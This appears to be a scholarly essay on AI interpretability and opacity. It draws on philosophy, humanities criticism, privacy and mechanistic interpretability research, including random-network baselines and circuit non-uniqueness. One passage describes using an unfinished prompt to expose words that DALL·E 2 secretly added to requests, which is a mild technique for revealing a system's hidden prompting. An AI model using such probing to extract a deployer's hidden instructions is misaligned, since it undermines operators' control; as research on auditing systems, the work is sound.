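A lawyer wants to find the training song that contributed most to a generated track. She tries different attribution methods and parts of the training data, keeping the random seed fixed so that chance differences don't distort the comparison. She also listens to the candidate songs. The interface saves each attempt so that she can return to it, and over many rounds she arrives at a likely answer.

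A musician trains probes to detect melody, accompaniment and background texture inside the model. On one passage for strings, each probe classifies the passage as its own category. Averaging their scores would hide the conflict, so the interface displays it. The musician may decide that her categories were too crude and invent a better category.

In all three cases, the person's questions change along the way, and a static explanation can't adapt to them. The design also gives power to whoever sets the options. If the interface offers no way to remove recordings by region, the developer can't discover the pattern. Morreale and colleagues therefore hold researchers responsible for which interpretations their tools make possible, and for whom they leave out. They have not tested the interface with users and acknowledge that their work is mainly conceptual.

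### Fazi and the missing common measure

Readers of a foreign text usually assume that its meaning can be put into their own language. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi doubts that this holds for neural networks. *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2021) starts from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Fazi thinks it won by playing differently from people, and that deep learning in general forms abstractions in its own way.

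Her main example is the recognition of a handwritten zero. A person might say that a zero looks like an upright oval. A network trained on thousands of scans detects complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels, stored as grids of numbers, and Fazi claims that no human being would or could have abstracted the same patterns. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To share an abstraction, the two sides need some experience in common.
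2. People and computing machines have no such experience in common.
3. Their abstractions are therefore *incommensurable*, which means that no common standard exists for measuring one against the other.
4. Research that tries to translate a network's abstractions into human terms may find that there is nothing to translate.

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where it described lengths with no common unit, such as the side and diagonal of a square. In the 1960s Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied it to scientific theories. Kuhn later distinguished translating a theory's terms from interpreting them. For example, no single word in modern chemistry translates "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, but historians can still learn what those chemists meant by it.

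If Fazi is right, some interpretability research has the wrong goal. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme to build interpretable models with interfaces that would explain them to users, but no interface could supply an equivalent in human terms if none exists. A fluent explanation would be something people had made for their own use, and its clarity would not be evidence that it was faithful to the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory optimism would probably be false as well. Regulators would have to rely more on a system's outcomes, its training data and its owners' decisions, none of which require translation.

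Later work counts against the strongest version of her claim. Grandmasters learned new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, which shows that people can acquire at least some of a machine's abstractions without already having words for them. This is what Kuhn meant by interpretation without translation. Language models also learn from human writing, so they share more with people than a program that has only played Go against itself. In the Dallas experiment, researchers predicted an answer by treating a group of features as representing a state.

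The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a more general objection to incommensurability in 1974. He argued that we can recognise something as a language only if we already understand part of it, and that nobody can stand outside two conceptual schemes and say that they have nothing in common. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that Davidson misdescribed Kuhn and Feyerabend, and denies that her own view leads to relativism. She points out that Kuhn came to treat incommensurability as local, affecting groups of related terms but not the rest of a language.

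A local version of Fazi's claim would be much easier to defend. Some features in a network would have ready human equivalents, people could learn others with effort, and some might stay out of reach. The last group could be large. *Circuit Tracing*, which Morreale and colleagues quote, admits that many of the most strongly connected features are hard to interpret. But on this version of the claim, researchers would have to discover incommensurability case by case, and Fazi's argument couldn't settle in advance how much they would find.

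### Critical reading of neural networks

Dobson (2023), a literary scholar, answers Fazi directly in *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks*. He thinks that declaring networks incommensurable with human understanding gives too much ground to those who claim that their models simply capture reality. He distinguishes explaining how a system works or reached a decision from interpreting what the ambiguities in its operation might mean. Following Ihde, he treats a language model as an interpretive instrument. A historian who uses one to sort letters relies on the model's interpretation of them, and should examine that interpretation as well as the letters.

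He recommends several ways to do so. One is to read the training data and its labels, which can reveal assumptions that nobody would notice in the finished model. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen did this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. After criticism like theirs, its managers removed many images and revised the categories.

Critics can also read outputs, using prompts designed to reveal how a system works. Fabian Offert and Thao Phan gave the image generator DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "A sign that spells", so that any words the system secretly added could appear on the sign. From the pictures, they concluded that OpenAI's attempt to reduce bias consisted of little more than adding terms for diversity to users' requests. They needed no access to the model, and their interpretation traced a puzzling output to a decision the company had made.

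Another useful approach is to study the cases a classifier gets wrong, as Jill Walker Rettberg does. When a classifier sorts actions into active and passive, its errors may show that the categories are ambiguous, in which case a more accurate classifier would not solve the problem.

Dobson wants humanists to look inside models whose weights are public. The basic version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, and a heat map of one head shows which words it links. Critics can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, or use LIME to see which words influenced a classification. These tools are no more reliable for critics than for engineers. Many of Dobson's examples are also small, open models, whereas outsiders can often read only the outputs of the most powerful commercial ones.

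### Judging generative AI by interpretation

A benchmark usually consists of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Kommers and colleagues think this works badly for systems that write letters, compose songs or hold conversations. Their reasons are that the meaning of such work depends on its context (*situatedness*), that several interpretations of it may be valid (*plurality*), and that those interpretations often conflict without anyone having made a mistake (*ambiguity*).

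They propose three principles for evaluation, which a chatbot that helps people write condolence letters can illustrate:

- **Benchmarks should be iterative.** A first draft may be suitably warm, but the test should continue after the user adds that the dead man had not spoken to his family for years. Kommers and colleagues cite a study in which signs of relationship building, such as emotionally validating replies, appeared only after several turns.
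- **Benchmarks should include people.** The same letter might help one user find her own words and lead another to stop trying. Evaluators can detect overreliance and manipulation much better when they watch people use a system. Another benchmark draws on more than 10,000 human annotations about cultural expectations.
- **Benchmarks should measure cultural context.** A reference to heaven may comfort one family and offend another. One existing test compares what Chinese and American viewers consider normal in AI-generated videos.

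These three principles would improve on a single score for "empathy", but they concern how a model behaves among people. A model could meet all three and still be just as opaque to an engineer who wants to know how it generates its text.

Kommers and colleagues also claim that generative models themselves interpret. They see the hermeneutic circle in a transformer's attention mechanism, which adjusts the representation of each token in light of the whole sequence, and vice versa. The resemblance is real but limited, and the circle describes what people do with a model better than what happens inside one. A human reader can explain why she changed her mind about the snow in the poem and defend the change to someone who disagrees. Kommers and colleagues accept that models do not interpret as people do, and Demichelis thinks that they interpret without understanding anything.

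### Telling a good reading from a bad one

If every explanation depends on its reader, it may seem that nobody can call one wrong. A company accused of discrimination could then offer a flattering reading of its own model and claim that this reading was as good as any other.

In the humanities, a critic must account for the whole text, including the passages that don't fit her reading. She must know what the words meant when the author wrote them, state the assumptions she starts from, and show why her reading is better than rival readings. Kommers and colleagues give the example of whether Andy Warhol's paintings of soup cans criticised American consumerism or celebrated it. They think people can reach a judgement, but that it depends heavily on their assumptions, which is a reason to state them.

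Morreale and colleagues rely on the same standards when they criticise the "Michael Jordan" supernode. They argue that the label is a bad reading because it leaves out part of the evidence. This argument works only if some readings are worse than others, whatever one thinks about where meaning comes from.

The same test applies to the label for the benefits office's component. "Complicated paperwork" is a poor reading if the component is also active on short, simple files with foreign surnames, and so is "nationality" if the component is inactive for foreign citizens with Dutch names. The regulator can also change only the surname and run the model again, which no critic can do with a novel. Careful reading helps the regulator choose which change to try, and the experiment can then rule out a reading that seemed to fit.

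People may agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether a music catalogue is colonial. An interface that shows both views is more honest than one that presents one as correct. But whether the model used a parent's surname is a question of fact, and treating it as ambiguous would mainly help the office that used the model.

### Reading when time is short

A hospital whose model has begun to recommend dangerous doses needs to act within minutes. Being invited to explore several rival interpretations would only delay it.

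The hospital can stop using the model without interpreting it, which is part of the answer. Slow reading is more useful before a system is deployed, when there is time to study its training data and failures, and afterwards, when investigators have to make sense of logs, contracts and conflicting testimony. *Interpretation; or, AI's Missing Algorithm* defends slow, deliberate reading against demands that universities adopt AI at once, and suggests that such urgency tends to serve the companies selling the technology. A hospital under pressure to buy a model could reasonably insist on the same slow reading.

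This answer works less well for a system that nobody can safely switch off, such as one that dispatches ambulances. Its engineers quickly need one diagnosis good enough to act on. The humanists' methods could have helped them choose a better system but offer little help in repairing this one.

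## When opacity is acceptable, and when it is worth protecting

The word "opacity" covers two different questions. One is whether it is acceptable for an ambulance service to depend on a dispatch model that its staff don't understand and can't switch off. The other is how much the service may know about its callers, such as their medical histories and habits. Readers can therefore confuse an argument for tolerating opaque machines with an argument about respecting people.

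### Relying on a model as people rely on experts

Patients follow their doctors' advice without being able to check the reasoning behind it, and most people consider this reasonable. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that people could sometimes rely on an opaque model in the same way. Patients trust a doctor because medical schools and licensing boards have examined her, and because a board can take away her licence. Ross therefore treats transparency as one way to find out whether a model deserves trust, and thinks there may be others.

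The argument builds on the philosopher John Hardwig's account of when a layperson may defer to an expert. The layperson has not carried out the inquiry, could not do so, and could not judge the evidence. Ross adapts this into three conditions for using an opaque model where the result matters ethically:

- Neither people nor readable models have done the task on the scale required.
- No readable model could practically do it as well.
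- Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available.

Someone must also weigh the benefits of success against the harm of failing and of leaving the task undone. Another philosopher, Robbins, would keep opaque AI out of all morally sensitive decisions. Ross rejects a blanket ban because giving up better forecasts of extreme weather or food shortages would also harm people. But the conditions still exclude many systems already in use. An opaque lending model fails them wherever Rudin is right that a readable model would predict repayment equally well.

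The comparison with experts also requires opaque AI to have a track record, and Ross admits that society's experience with it is "short and checkered". A useful record has to come from new cases in which somebody checked the outcome. One tentative suggestion is to measure a model's history in epochs, or passes through its training data, since a network completes a great many in a few years. This isn't convincing, because each epoch repeats the same data and doesn't show how the model performs on new cases.

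Opaque models also need independent checks. Ross suggests building several with different designs and data, and seeing whether they agree. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they all learned from the same discriminatory lending records, they could be wrong together in as many as 10% of cases.

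Agreement between models also can't fully replace a licensing board. The board's members are doctors, so they can question a colleague's reasoning. There may be no peers who can question a network's reasoning in this way, so its examiners may be able to judge it only by its results.

Finally, someone has to be answerable for what an opaque model does. Ross thinks trust in experts depends more on institutions than on the experts' good intentions, so a model's lack of good intentions need not matter. But withdrawing a model does not punish it, so the hospital or lender that uses it has to accept responsibility. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), using an unpredictable system can be negligent if its users can foresee dangerous outcomes. An organization that knows it can't predict its model's behavior therefore has a weaker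 excuse when the model does harm.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already accepts a good deal of opacity. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use these drugs because patients who take them do better. Bloodletting, by contrast, had an elaborate theory behind it for centuries but didn't help most patients. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, showing that a method works can matter more than explaining how.

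As Lazar pointed out, this reasoning depends on trials, trust and shared interests, which are often missing when a court or lender uses a model. It has limits in medicine too, since a model can be accurate on old records and still harm patients, as the pneumonia model could have done. The equivalent of a drug trial would measure whether patients do better when doctors use the model. A hospital that retrains its model every month may need to test it again each time, because the model, unlike a drug, changes after its trial.

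### Are machines held to a stricter standard?

Human decision-makers are opaque too, so some philosophers suspect a double standard. As Ross summarises the dispute, Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed rules demand more transparency from AI than is normal or necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that there may well be a double standard, but that it is appropriate. Ross thinks both sides compare AI with the wrong people, because we expect ordinary people to give reasons that most others can follow but don't expect this of specialists.

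We have good reason to hold a lender's model to a higher standard than a loan officer. An officer's unfair habit affects only the applicants she sees, and a colleague might decide differently, but a model with the same habit turns away the same kind of applicant at every branch. We can also test the model more strictly, because an examiner can run it again with only the applicant's surname changed, whereas an officer given the second file would remember the first.

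None of this requires a lender to explain every unit in its network. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, observes that people already face very strict demands for justification in courts and wherever safety is critical, and more relaxed ones in most other settings. Rules for AI could vary in the same way, requiring more justification for bail decisions than for restaurant recommendations.

### Governing the opacity that remains

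Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, propose a way to manage opacity that nobody can remove. They call it LoBOX, short for "Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability". It separates *accidental* opacity, which comes from poor interfaces, missing documents or secrecy, from *per se* opacity, which comes from the complexity of the model and affects even its developers. An institution using LoBOX would go through three stages:

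1. Reduce accidental opacity, for example with clear documents and interfaces that suit their users.
2. Set bounds on the opacity that remains. Staff use tools such as SHAP to check the model and write down when they may rely on it.
3. Ask people to trust the institution's oversight instead of understanding the model. This requires outside audits, appeals, and staff who can overrule the system.

Complaints and audit results can send the institution back to an earlier stage. Herrera and Calderón compare this kind of trust to trust in vaccines, which most people accept without knowing the biochemistry.

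In one of their own examples, a group of banks uses a deep network to approve loans. The explanations it produces differ widely between similar applicants, and customers can't act on them. Marginalised applicants do worse, but no single variable explains the gap. The regulator makes the banks publish differences in approval rates between protected groups and requires regular audits with synthetic data. It also sets up a joint review board, appoints an ombudsperson, and bans updates to the model without new certification.

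These measures would help some applicants a great deal. The ombudsperson could, for example, have someone correct a clerk's mistake in an applicant's file. But audits and published statistics would not tell an applicant what would get her the loan. The ombudsperson could find out by running the model on altered inputs, so even good oversight relies on some interpretability.

The proposal's main weakness is that it leaves the question of whether the banks need the network until too late. A network's complexity is unavoidable only after a bank has chosen to use one. Herrera and Calderón do allow repeated failures to trigger a redesign, including a simpler model, but by then the banks have already turned people down. Ross's conditions are better here because they raise the question before anyone uses the system.

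LoBOX also needs institutions that people have reason to trust. Herrera and Calderón acknowledge that such trust is often limited in the Global South, and say that European rules presuppose a fairly high level of it. But European institutions may not always deserve that trust. The Dutch tax office, for example, wrongly accused parents of fraud. The framework is still largely theoretical, and Herrera and Calderón say they have not yet fully worked out how to put it into practice.

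### What nobody can know in advance

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by asking who lacks the knowledge and whether they could get it. Suppose a bank refuses someone a credit card:

- With **shallow opacity**, the bank could find out why but doesn't tell her.
- With **standard opacity**, the bank's own analysts can't explain the result either.
- With **deep opacity**, even a perfect expert could not say what the data about her might eventually reveal.

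Deep opacity comes from the data more than from the model. Experts know what today's methods can extract from a dataset, but not what future methods will extract or what combining the dataset with another will reveal. If a bank deletes the names from its records, a customer with a rare nationality may still be identifiable. Müller argues that any data containing information could reveal something about someone.

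He concludes that people often can't give informed consent to the use of their data, because consent requires knowing at least the main implications, which nobody can know in these cases. A customer who shares her bank history to get a loan can't foresee that a later method will detect an illness from her spending.

Müller's argument goes a little too far. Patients can consent to experimental surgery even though the surgeon can't predict every result. They know the purpose and that the outcome is uncertain, and they can refuse further treatment. But someone who has shared data often can't retrieve the copies or learn about new uses. The argument is therefore strongest against open-ended consent. A customer could still reasonably agree to let one lender use her records for one decision and then delete them.

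He also describes a technique, *local differential privacy*, that lets researchers learn about a population without collecting reliable facts about individuals. Suppose a researcher asks borrowers whether they have ever missed a payment. Each borrower secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If p is the true share of borrowers who have missed a payment, then

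share answering "yes" = ½p + ¼.

If 40% say "yes", p is 30%. A single "yes" is only weak evidence that a borrower has missed a payment, because 75% of those who have missed one will say "yes", but so will 25% of those who haven't. The technique suits research on whole populations, but not a lender assessing one applicant.

### Glissant's right to opacity

Édouard Glissant, a poet and philosopher from Martinique, thought people should not have to be fully knowable to others to be respected. He called this the right to opacity, and recalled first claiming it at a congress in Mexico in 1969 (Loock, 2012). France colonised Martinique, a Caribbean island it still governs, and plantations there used enslaved labour. Allar (2015) explains in *The Case for Incomprehension* that Glissant believed the island's Creole began partly as a deliberate way to avoid being understood by white plantation families.

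He set out his reasons in *For Opacity*, a chapter of his book *Poetics of Relation* (1990):

1. Western thought has tended to make understanding a condition of acceptance. To accept you, I must first measure you on a scale that lets me compare and judge.
2. The scale is mine, so measuring you reduces you to what it can record.
3. Recognising your right to be *different* removes the ranking, but I still describe you by how you depart from my norm.
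4. People therefore also need a right to opacity, which protects what nobody can reduce to such a scale.
5. This need not separate us, because I can work with you or feel solidarity with you without grasping who you are.

The French verb for "understand", *comprendre*, comes from a Latin word for seizing, and Glissant objects to understanding as a form of seizing. But he does not want people to withdraw from one another, and Allar notes that Glissant criticised Martinican Creole for becoming too insular. Allar also argues that opacity in Glissant's work is also creative, because a difficult poem lets readers help make its meaning.

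Scholars disagree about how political the idea is. According to Allar, Peter Hallward thinks that Glissant's later work turned from particular struggles to an apolitical kind of poetry, while Celia Britton sees a new approach to the same political questions. *The Politics of Édouard Glissant's Right to Opacity* (2019) treats opacity as something people have to achieve politically rather than a protection they already have.

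A welfare office could respect Glissant's right to opacity and still ask a claimant about her income, because it needs that information to pay her the correct amount. The right has more force against a score that turns hundreds of facts about her into a judgement of what sort of person she is. A faithful explanation of that score would not answer Glissant's objection, because it would only show her how the office had measured her, and he objects to people being measured in this way.

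### Being opaque to a machine

The artist and writer Zach Blas applied Glissant's idea to digital identification in *Informatic Opacity* (2018). His examples are a biometric template at a border and an instant credit check, which reduce people to data that fit a common standard. He holds that people are always opaque already and that power violates their opacity, so the aim is to resist the violation.

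Blas points out that being opaque to a person is different from being opaque to a machine. A drone's thermal camera may detect someone hiding at night even if its operator can't see them. Protesters who wear masks and people who encrypt their messages are trying to be opaque to machines as well.

He acknowledges that opacity can be dangerous. Airport scanners misread the bodies of transgender people, who may then be searched as suspected terrorists. As more of life depends on identification, people whom machines can't identify may lose basic rights. A migrant with no credit history is opaque to a lender in this sense, and the lender may refuse her a loan because of it. Opacity protects her only if she can choose it without losing access to things she needs.

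Moriarty-Cole (2025), in *Poetics of machinic opacity*, applies Glissant's idea of opacity to the machines themselves. Bayesian methods can reduce a model's technical opacity by measuring its uncertainty, such as by reporting that a loan applicant's chance of repaying is probably between 40% and 80%. Moriarty-Cole argues that these methods can't remove *machinic opacity*, which arises when many computer systems interact with society on a scale beyond human experience. He proposes a cultural response, in which people treat what they can't know as a source of new creative work and use Glissant's right to opacity to protect different ways of life. This may help artists and communities live with such systems, but it offers little to someone who needs to overturn a decision.

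### Could a company claim the right?

If opacity is a right "for everyone", as Glissant wrote, a company might claim it for its models. In *What the Devil do they Mean When they Say "Crystal Clear?"*, Desimone asks whether offshore bankers on islands near Martinique would welcome such a right, and answers that Glissant distinguished opacity from obscurantism. The distinction helps, but a bank could still claim that its secrecy is opacity.

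Whether opacity deserves protection depends on who is measuring whom. Glissant wanted to protect people from powerful outsiders who judged them by the outsiders' own standards. A lender with a secret score sets the standard, as those outsiders did. If it claimed a right to opacity against its applicants, it would use Glissant's idea to protect the powerful party from the people it judges. The score also has no culture or way of life that an explanation could damage.

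Some organisations can claim the right to opacity too, however. Benjamin P. Davis, in Critical Legal Thinking's *Édouard Glissant* (2023), relates the right to the claims of Indigenous nations, which ask states to respect traditions that most citizens don't understand. He also suggests reading it as a right of asylum from companies and devices that try to seize people's attention. An Indigenous council could therefore have a good claim to keep a ceremony private from the state, but a much weaker claim to keep secret a model it uses to decide which of its members get housing. A bank's employees also have a right to a private life, but this doesn't entitle them to hide how they decide on loans.

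LoBOX is easy to misread because it also presents opacity as positive. Herrera and Calderón want institutions to justify opaque systems, whereas Glissant wanted people not to have to justify themselves. *Beyond Verification* (2025) notes that legal frameworks have traditionally combined opacity for individuals with transparency for institutions.

### When an explanation exposes someone

That combination fails when a full account of an institution's decisions would reveal facts about other people. A lender might explain a refusal by showing the applicant three similar people it turned down, and so disclose those people's finances. Removing their names may not protect them, for the reasons Müller gives.

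Numbers can also leak. Suppose a lender's attributions compare each applicant with a group of ten customers whose average score is 0.70. By completeness, the attributions add up to the gap between her score and that average, so an applicant who knows her own score can work out the average. If one more customer joins the group and the average falls to 0.65, the newcomer's score must be

11 × 0.65 − 10 × 0.70 = 0.15.

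Anyone who knows who joined now knows that this person is a poor risk.

The lender could add random noise to the attributions to hide one person's effect, but this would make the explanation much less faithful. One person can shift the average of ten scores by up to about 0.1, so the noise would have to be about that large, which is nearly the ⅛ that SHAP gave each feature in the earlier loan example. Averaging over a larger group is a better solution. Among 10,000 customers, one person moves the average by at most 0.0001, and ordinary rounding hides the change.

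Explanations can also put the applicant's own privacy at risk. A lender can't suggest changes that are realistic for a woman caring for a disabled child unless it knows about the child. Offering her several options and letting her choose would be less intrusive than collecting enough information to choose for her.

Interpretability can also protect privacy. *Beyond Verification* proposes using explanations to check whether a system's decisions leak personal data. If a benefits office grants a payment only to people with a particular illness, anyone who learns of the payment also learns of the illness. If an explanation showed the office how much the decision depends on the illness, the office would know to keep the payment confidential.

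A harder conflict arises when regulators look for discrimination. Banks can't publish approval rates by ethnicity unless someone knows their applicants' ethnicity, and the Dutch benefits scandal shows how an office can misuse such information. A regulator could reduce this risk by having an independent body hold the records, so that the staff who decide on loans never see them.

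## Are explanations found in a network or made by the interpreter?

Researchers who compare their work to biology think that a trained network contains mechanisms for them to discover. Morreale and colleagues think that an explanation only comes into being when a particular person uses a particular tool in a particular context. This may sound like a dispute that no experiment could affect, but the first view implies three things that researchers can check:

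1. Independent methods should converge on the same explanation of the same behaviour.
2. Interventions on the network should have the effects that the explanation predicts.
3. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, should yield no explanation.

If interpreters make explanations, the results should vary with the tool and the person using it, and someone determined enough should find meaning even in a random network. But neither disagreement nor agreement between results would settle the question alone. Two methods might disagree because the network has two mechanisms and each method found a different one, and researchers might agree only because they trained in the same laboratory.

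### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to change with the photographs, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

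*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. In place of the salmon, the researchers used BERT, a language model from 2018, with random numbers instead of its trained weights. They gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether its internal activity correlated with whether each review was positive. Some correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level. A probe trained on the same activity also did better than guessing.

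Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but other cases are harder to dismiss. Some saliency maps hardly change when researchers randomise the network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features from random transformers, and other teams have obtained circuits and whole algorithms from random networks.

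The third prediction therefore fails as stated, but the probe in the BERT experiment probably did find something real. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" usually goes with a bad review. That information was already in the sentences, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had computed the reviewer's opinion.

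### Comparing a finding with random networks

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A pollster who interviews 1,000 voters reports a margin of error. Likewise, a researcher who derives an explanation from a limited set of prompts should report how much it would change with other prompts, settings or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). They should also test it against a null hypothesis, for example that a network with random weights would give an equally good result.

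The test needs a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on several random networks of the same design and calculates

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks tested).

Suppose a probe trained on a network identifies positive reviews with 78% accuracy. The researcher makes 19 random versions of the network and trains a new probe on each. If three of these probes reach 78% or more, p is (1 + 3)/(1 + 19) = 0.20, so the result is unremarkable. If none does, p is 1/20 = 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 networks. Guessing would score about 50%, so 78% looks impressive even when random networks can match it.

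Something like this happened with the real BERT. Probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish any layer from 100 random versions of the model. In a second experiment, where probes identified parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.

A third experiment had a more positive result. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random versions in this experiment kept the model's trained codes for words and scrambled only the layers that process them. The codes alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. Training the layers therefore improved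 the predictions, although much of what the probe could detect was already in the codes.

These tests take fairly little compute, since researchers can randomise a network without retraining it. They are not meant for exploratory work, where people are still looking for ideas to test. A finding that passes depends in some way on the network's training, but it may still be the wrong explanation, because several incompatible explanations could pass.

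### One behaviour, thousands of circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for incompatible explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1:

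(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y).

It could also check for the two acceptable cases separately:

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x).

The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so they are rival accounts of how a network computes it.

The network had two hidden layers with three units each. The team first looked for circuits that could do the whole task with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a simple logical step. On average, about 536 different readings fitted each circuit's activity.

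The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that might carry them out. A placement passed only if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always had the same effect on the output. They found 159 placements that passed, with at least one for each algorithm.

The 159 placements are stronger evidence of a problem than the 85 circuits, because the placements passed a causal test and still conflicted with one another. Each circuit can do the task with the rest of the network deleted, but the intact network may use several of them together.

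Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because it left fewer spare units.

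Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks are very different from language models. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why, which seems fair.

### Features that change between training runs

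A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, so two runs on the same model can end with different features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failure modes.

An invented example shows how it can arise. Suppose a model records the time as a direction in the plane of two units, like the hour hand of a clock, and every time is equally common. An autoencoder with three features might place them at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock in one run and at 1, 5 and 9 in another. Turning all three directions by the same angle leaves the average error and the sparsity penalty unchanged, so neither result scores better in training. Researchers who each studied one run would report different features for the same model, such as noon in one case and one o'clock in the other.

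The clock is in the model, but the autoencoder divides it into three parts. If the model used only three directions, separate runs of the autoencoder would be much more likely to find the same three. Features that reappear across runs are therefore more likely to be something the model uses, although all the runs share the method's assumptions and could repeat the same mistake.

The number of features also depends on the researcher's choices. Under some settings, what looked like one feature splits into several narrower ones. According to Williams and colleagues, researchers often treat this splitting as a defect because they assume the network has a single correct set of parts, and that assumption may be wrong.

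### The "Michael Jordan" features

Researchers make further choices when they group features by hand. In one example, *Circuit Tracing* explains how a small 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Morreale and colleagues criticised the "Michael Jordan" group of features from this example because some of the features respond more strongly to other things.

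The researchers at Anthropic write that they deliberately included some features with several unrelated meanings in the group, as long as the features shared something relevant to the prompt. They mention one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The group also contains features for the name "Michael" and for other celebrities, so the label is wrong as a description of what each feature represents in general.

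The label "Michael Jordan" works better as a description of what the group does in this sentence. When the researchers suppressed the group, the model's answer changed a lot and a second group, labelled "sport", changed less. Suppressing the "sport" group had a similar pattern of effects. This supports the researchers' claim that the two groups contribute along separate paths. It doesn't show that every member of the "Michael Jordan" group matters, because they suppressed the whole group at once. Suppressing the "synergy" feature alone could test whether that feature matters.

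The best way to group features depends on the task. Another prompt in *Circuit Tracing* asks the model to form an acronym from a name that includes the word "Digital". Three features respond to that word in different letter cases and contexts, and the researchers grouped them because only the first letter matters for the acronym. For a question about capitalisation, they would have had to keep some of them separate.

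Other interpreters may still arrive at similar groups. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model grouped features using their descriptions. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. On two-step questions about capitals, it recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The groupings therefore reflect more than one researcher's judgment. But a language model learns its categories from human writing, so its agreement with people is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source.

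### How closely the replacement model matches

Attribution graphs describe a replacement model, so errors in how it matches the original could affect the explanation before anyone labels a feature. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original predicted the next token incorrectly or with at least 80% confidence, so it was harder than a test on randomly sampled text.

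On a single prompt, the replacement model's outputs match the original's perfectly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the replacement missed. Testing the replacement therefore requires making the same intervention in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the changes in their activity had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs did better at predicting which features would affect which others. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of suppressing features in the original model.

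Predictions about particular answers had mixed success too. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add 36 and 59 by working out the last digit and the rough size of the total along separate paths. When the researchers suppressed features for the final 6, the model answered 98, consistent with 9 + 9 ending in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. *Circuit Tracing* warns against reading too much into these numbers.

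Researchers using other methods also found that language models add numbers by combining several rough shortcuts, which independently supports the broader account of addition. The scientific view predicts this kind of convergence.

Elsewhere the choice of tool changed the explanation. The researchers asked a model to complete an analogy, "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features, which made the graph much easier to read but hid the reinforcement. If the original model does use this reinforcement, the simpler graph misrepresents how it works.

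### What interventions can settle

Researchers who want to discover mechanisms can accept most of these results and make weaker claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability claims often go beyond their evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to match claims to evidence, and illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests.

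| Question | What an answer can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Association: does this activity go with refusing? | A probe can detect refusals from this layer | That this layer produces refusals |
| Intervention: does altering the activity change how often the model refuses? | The alteration affects refusals under the tested conditions | That this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that it will work on new attacks |
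| Counterfactual: would altering the activity have made the model refuse this prompt? | The alteration would have caused a refusal in this case | That the same is true of other prompts |

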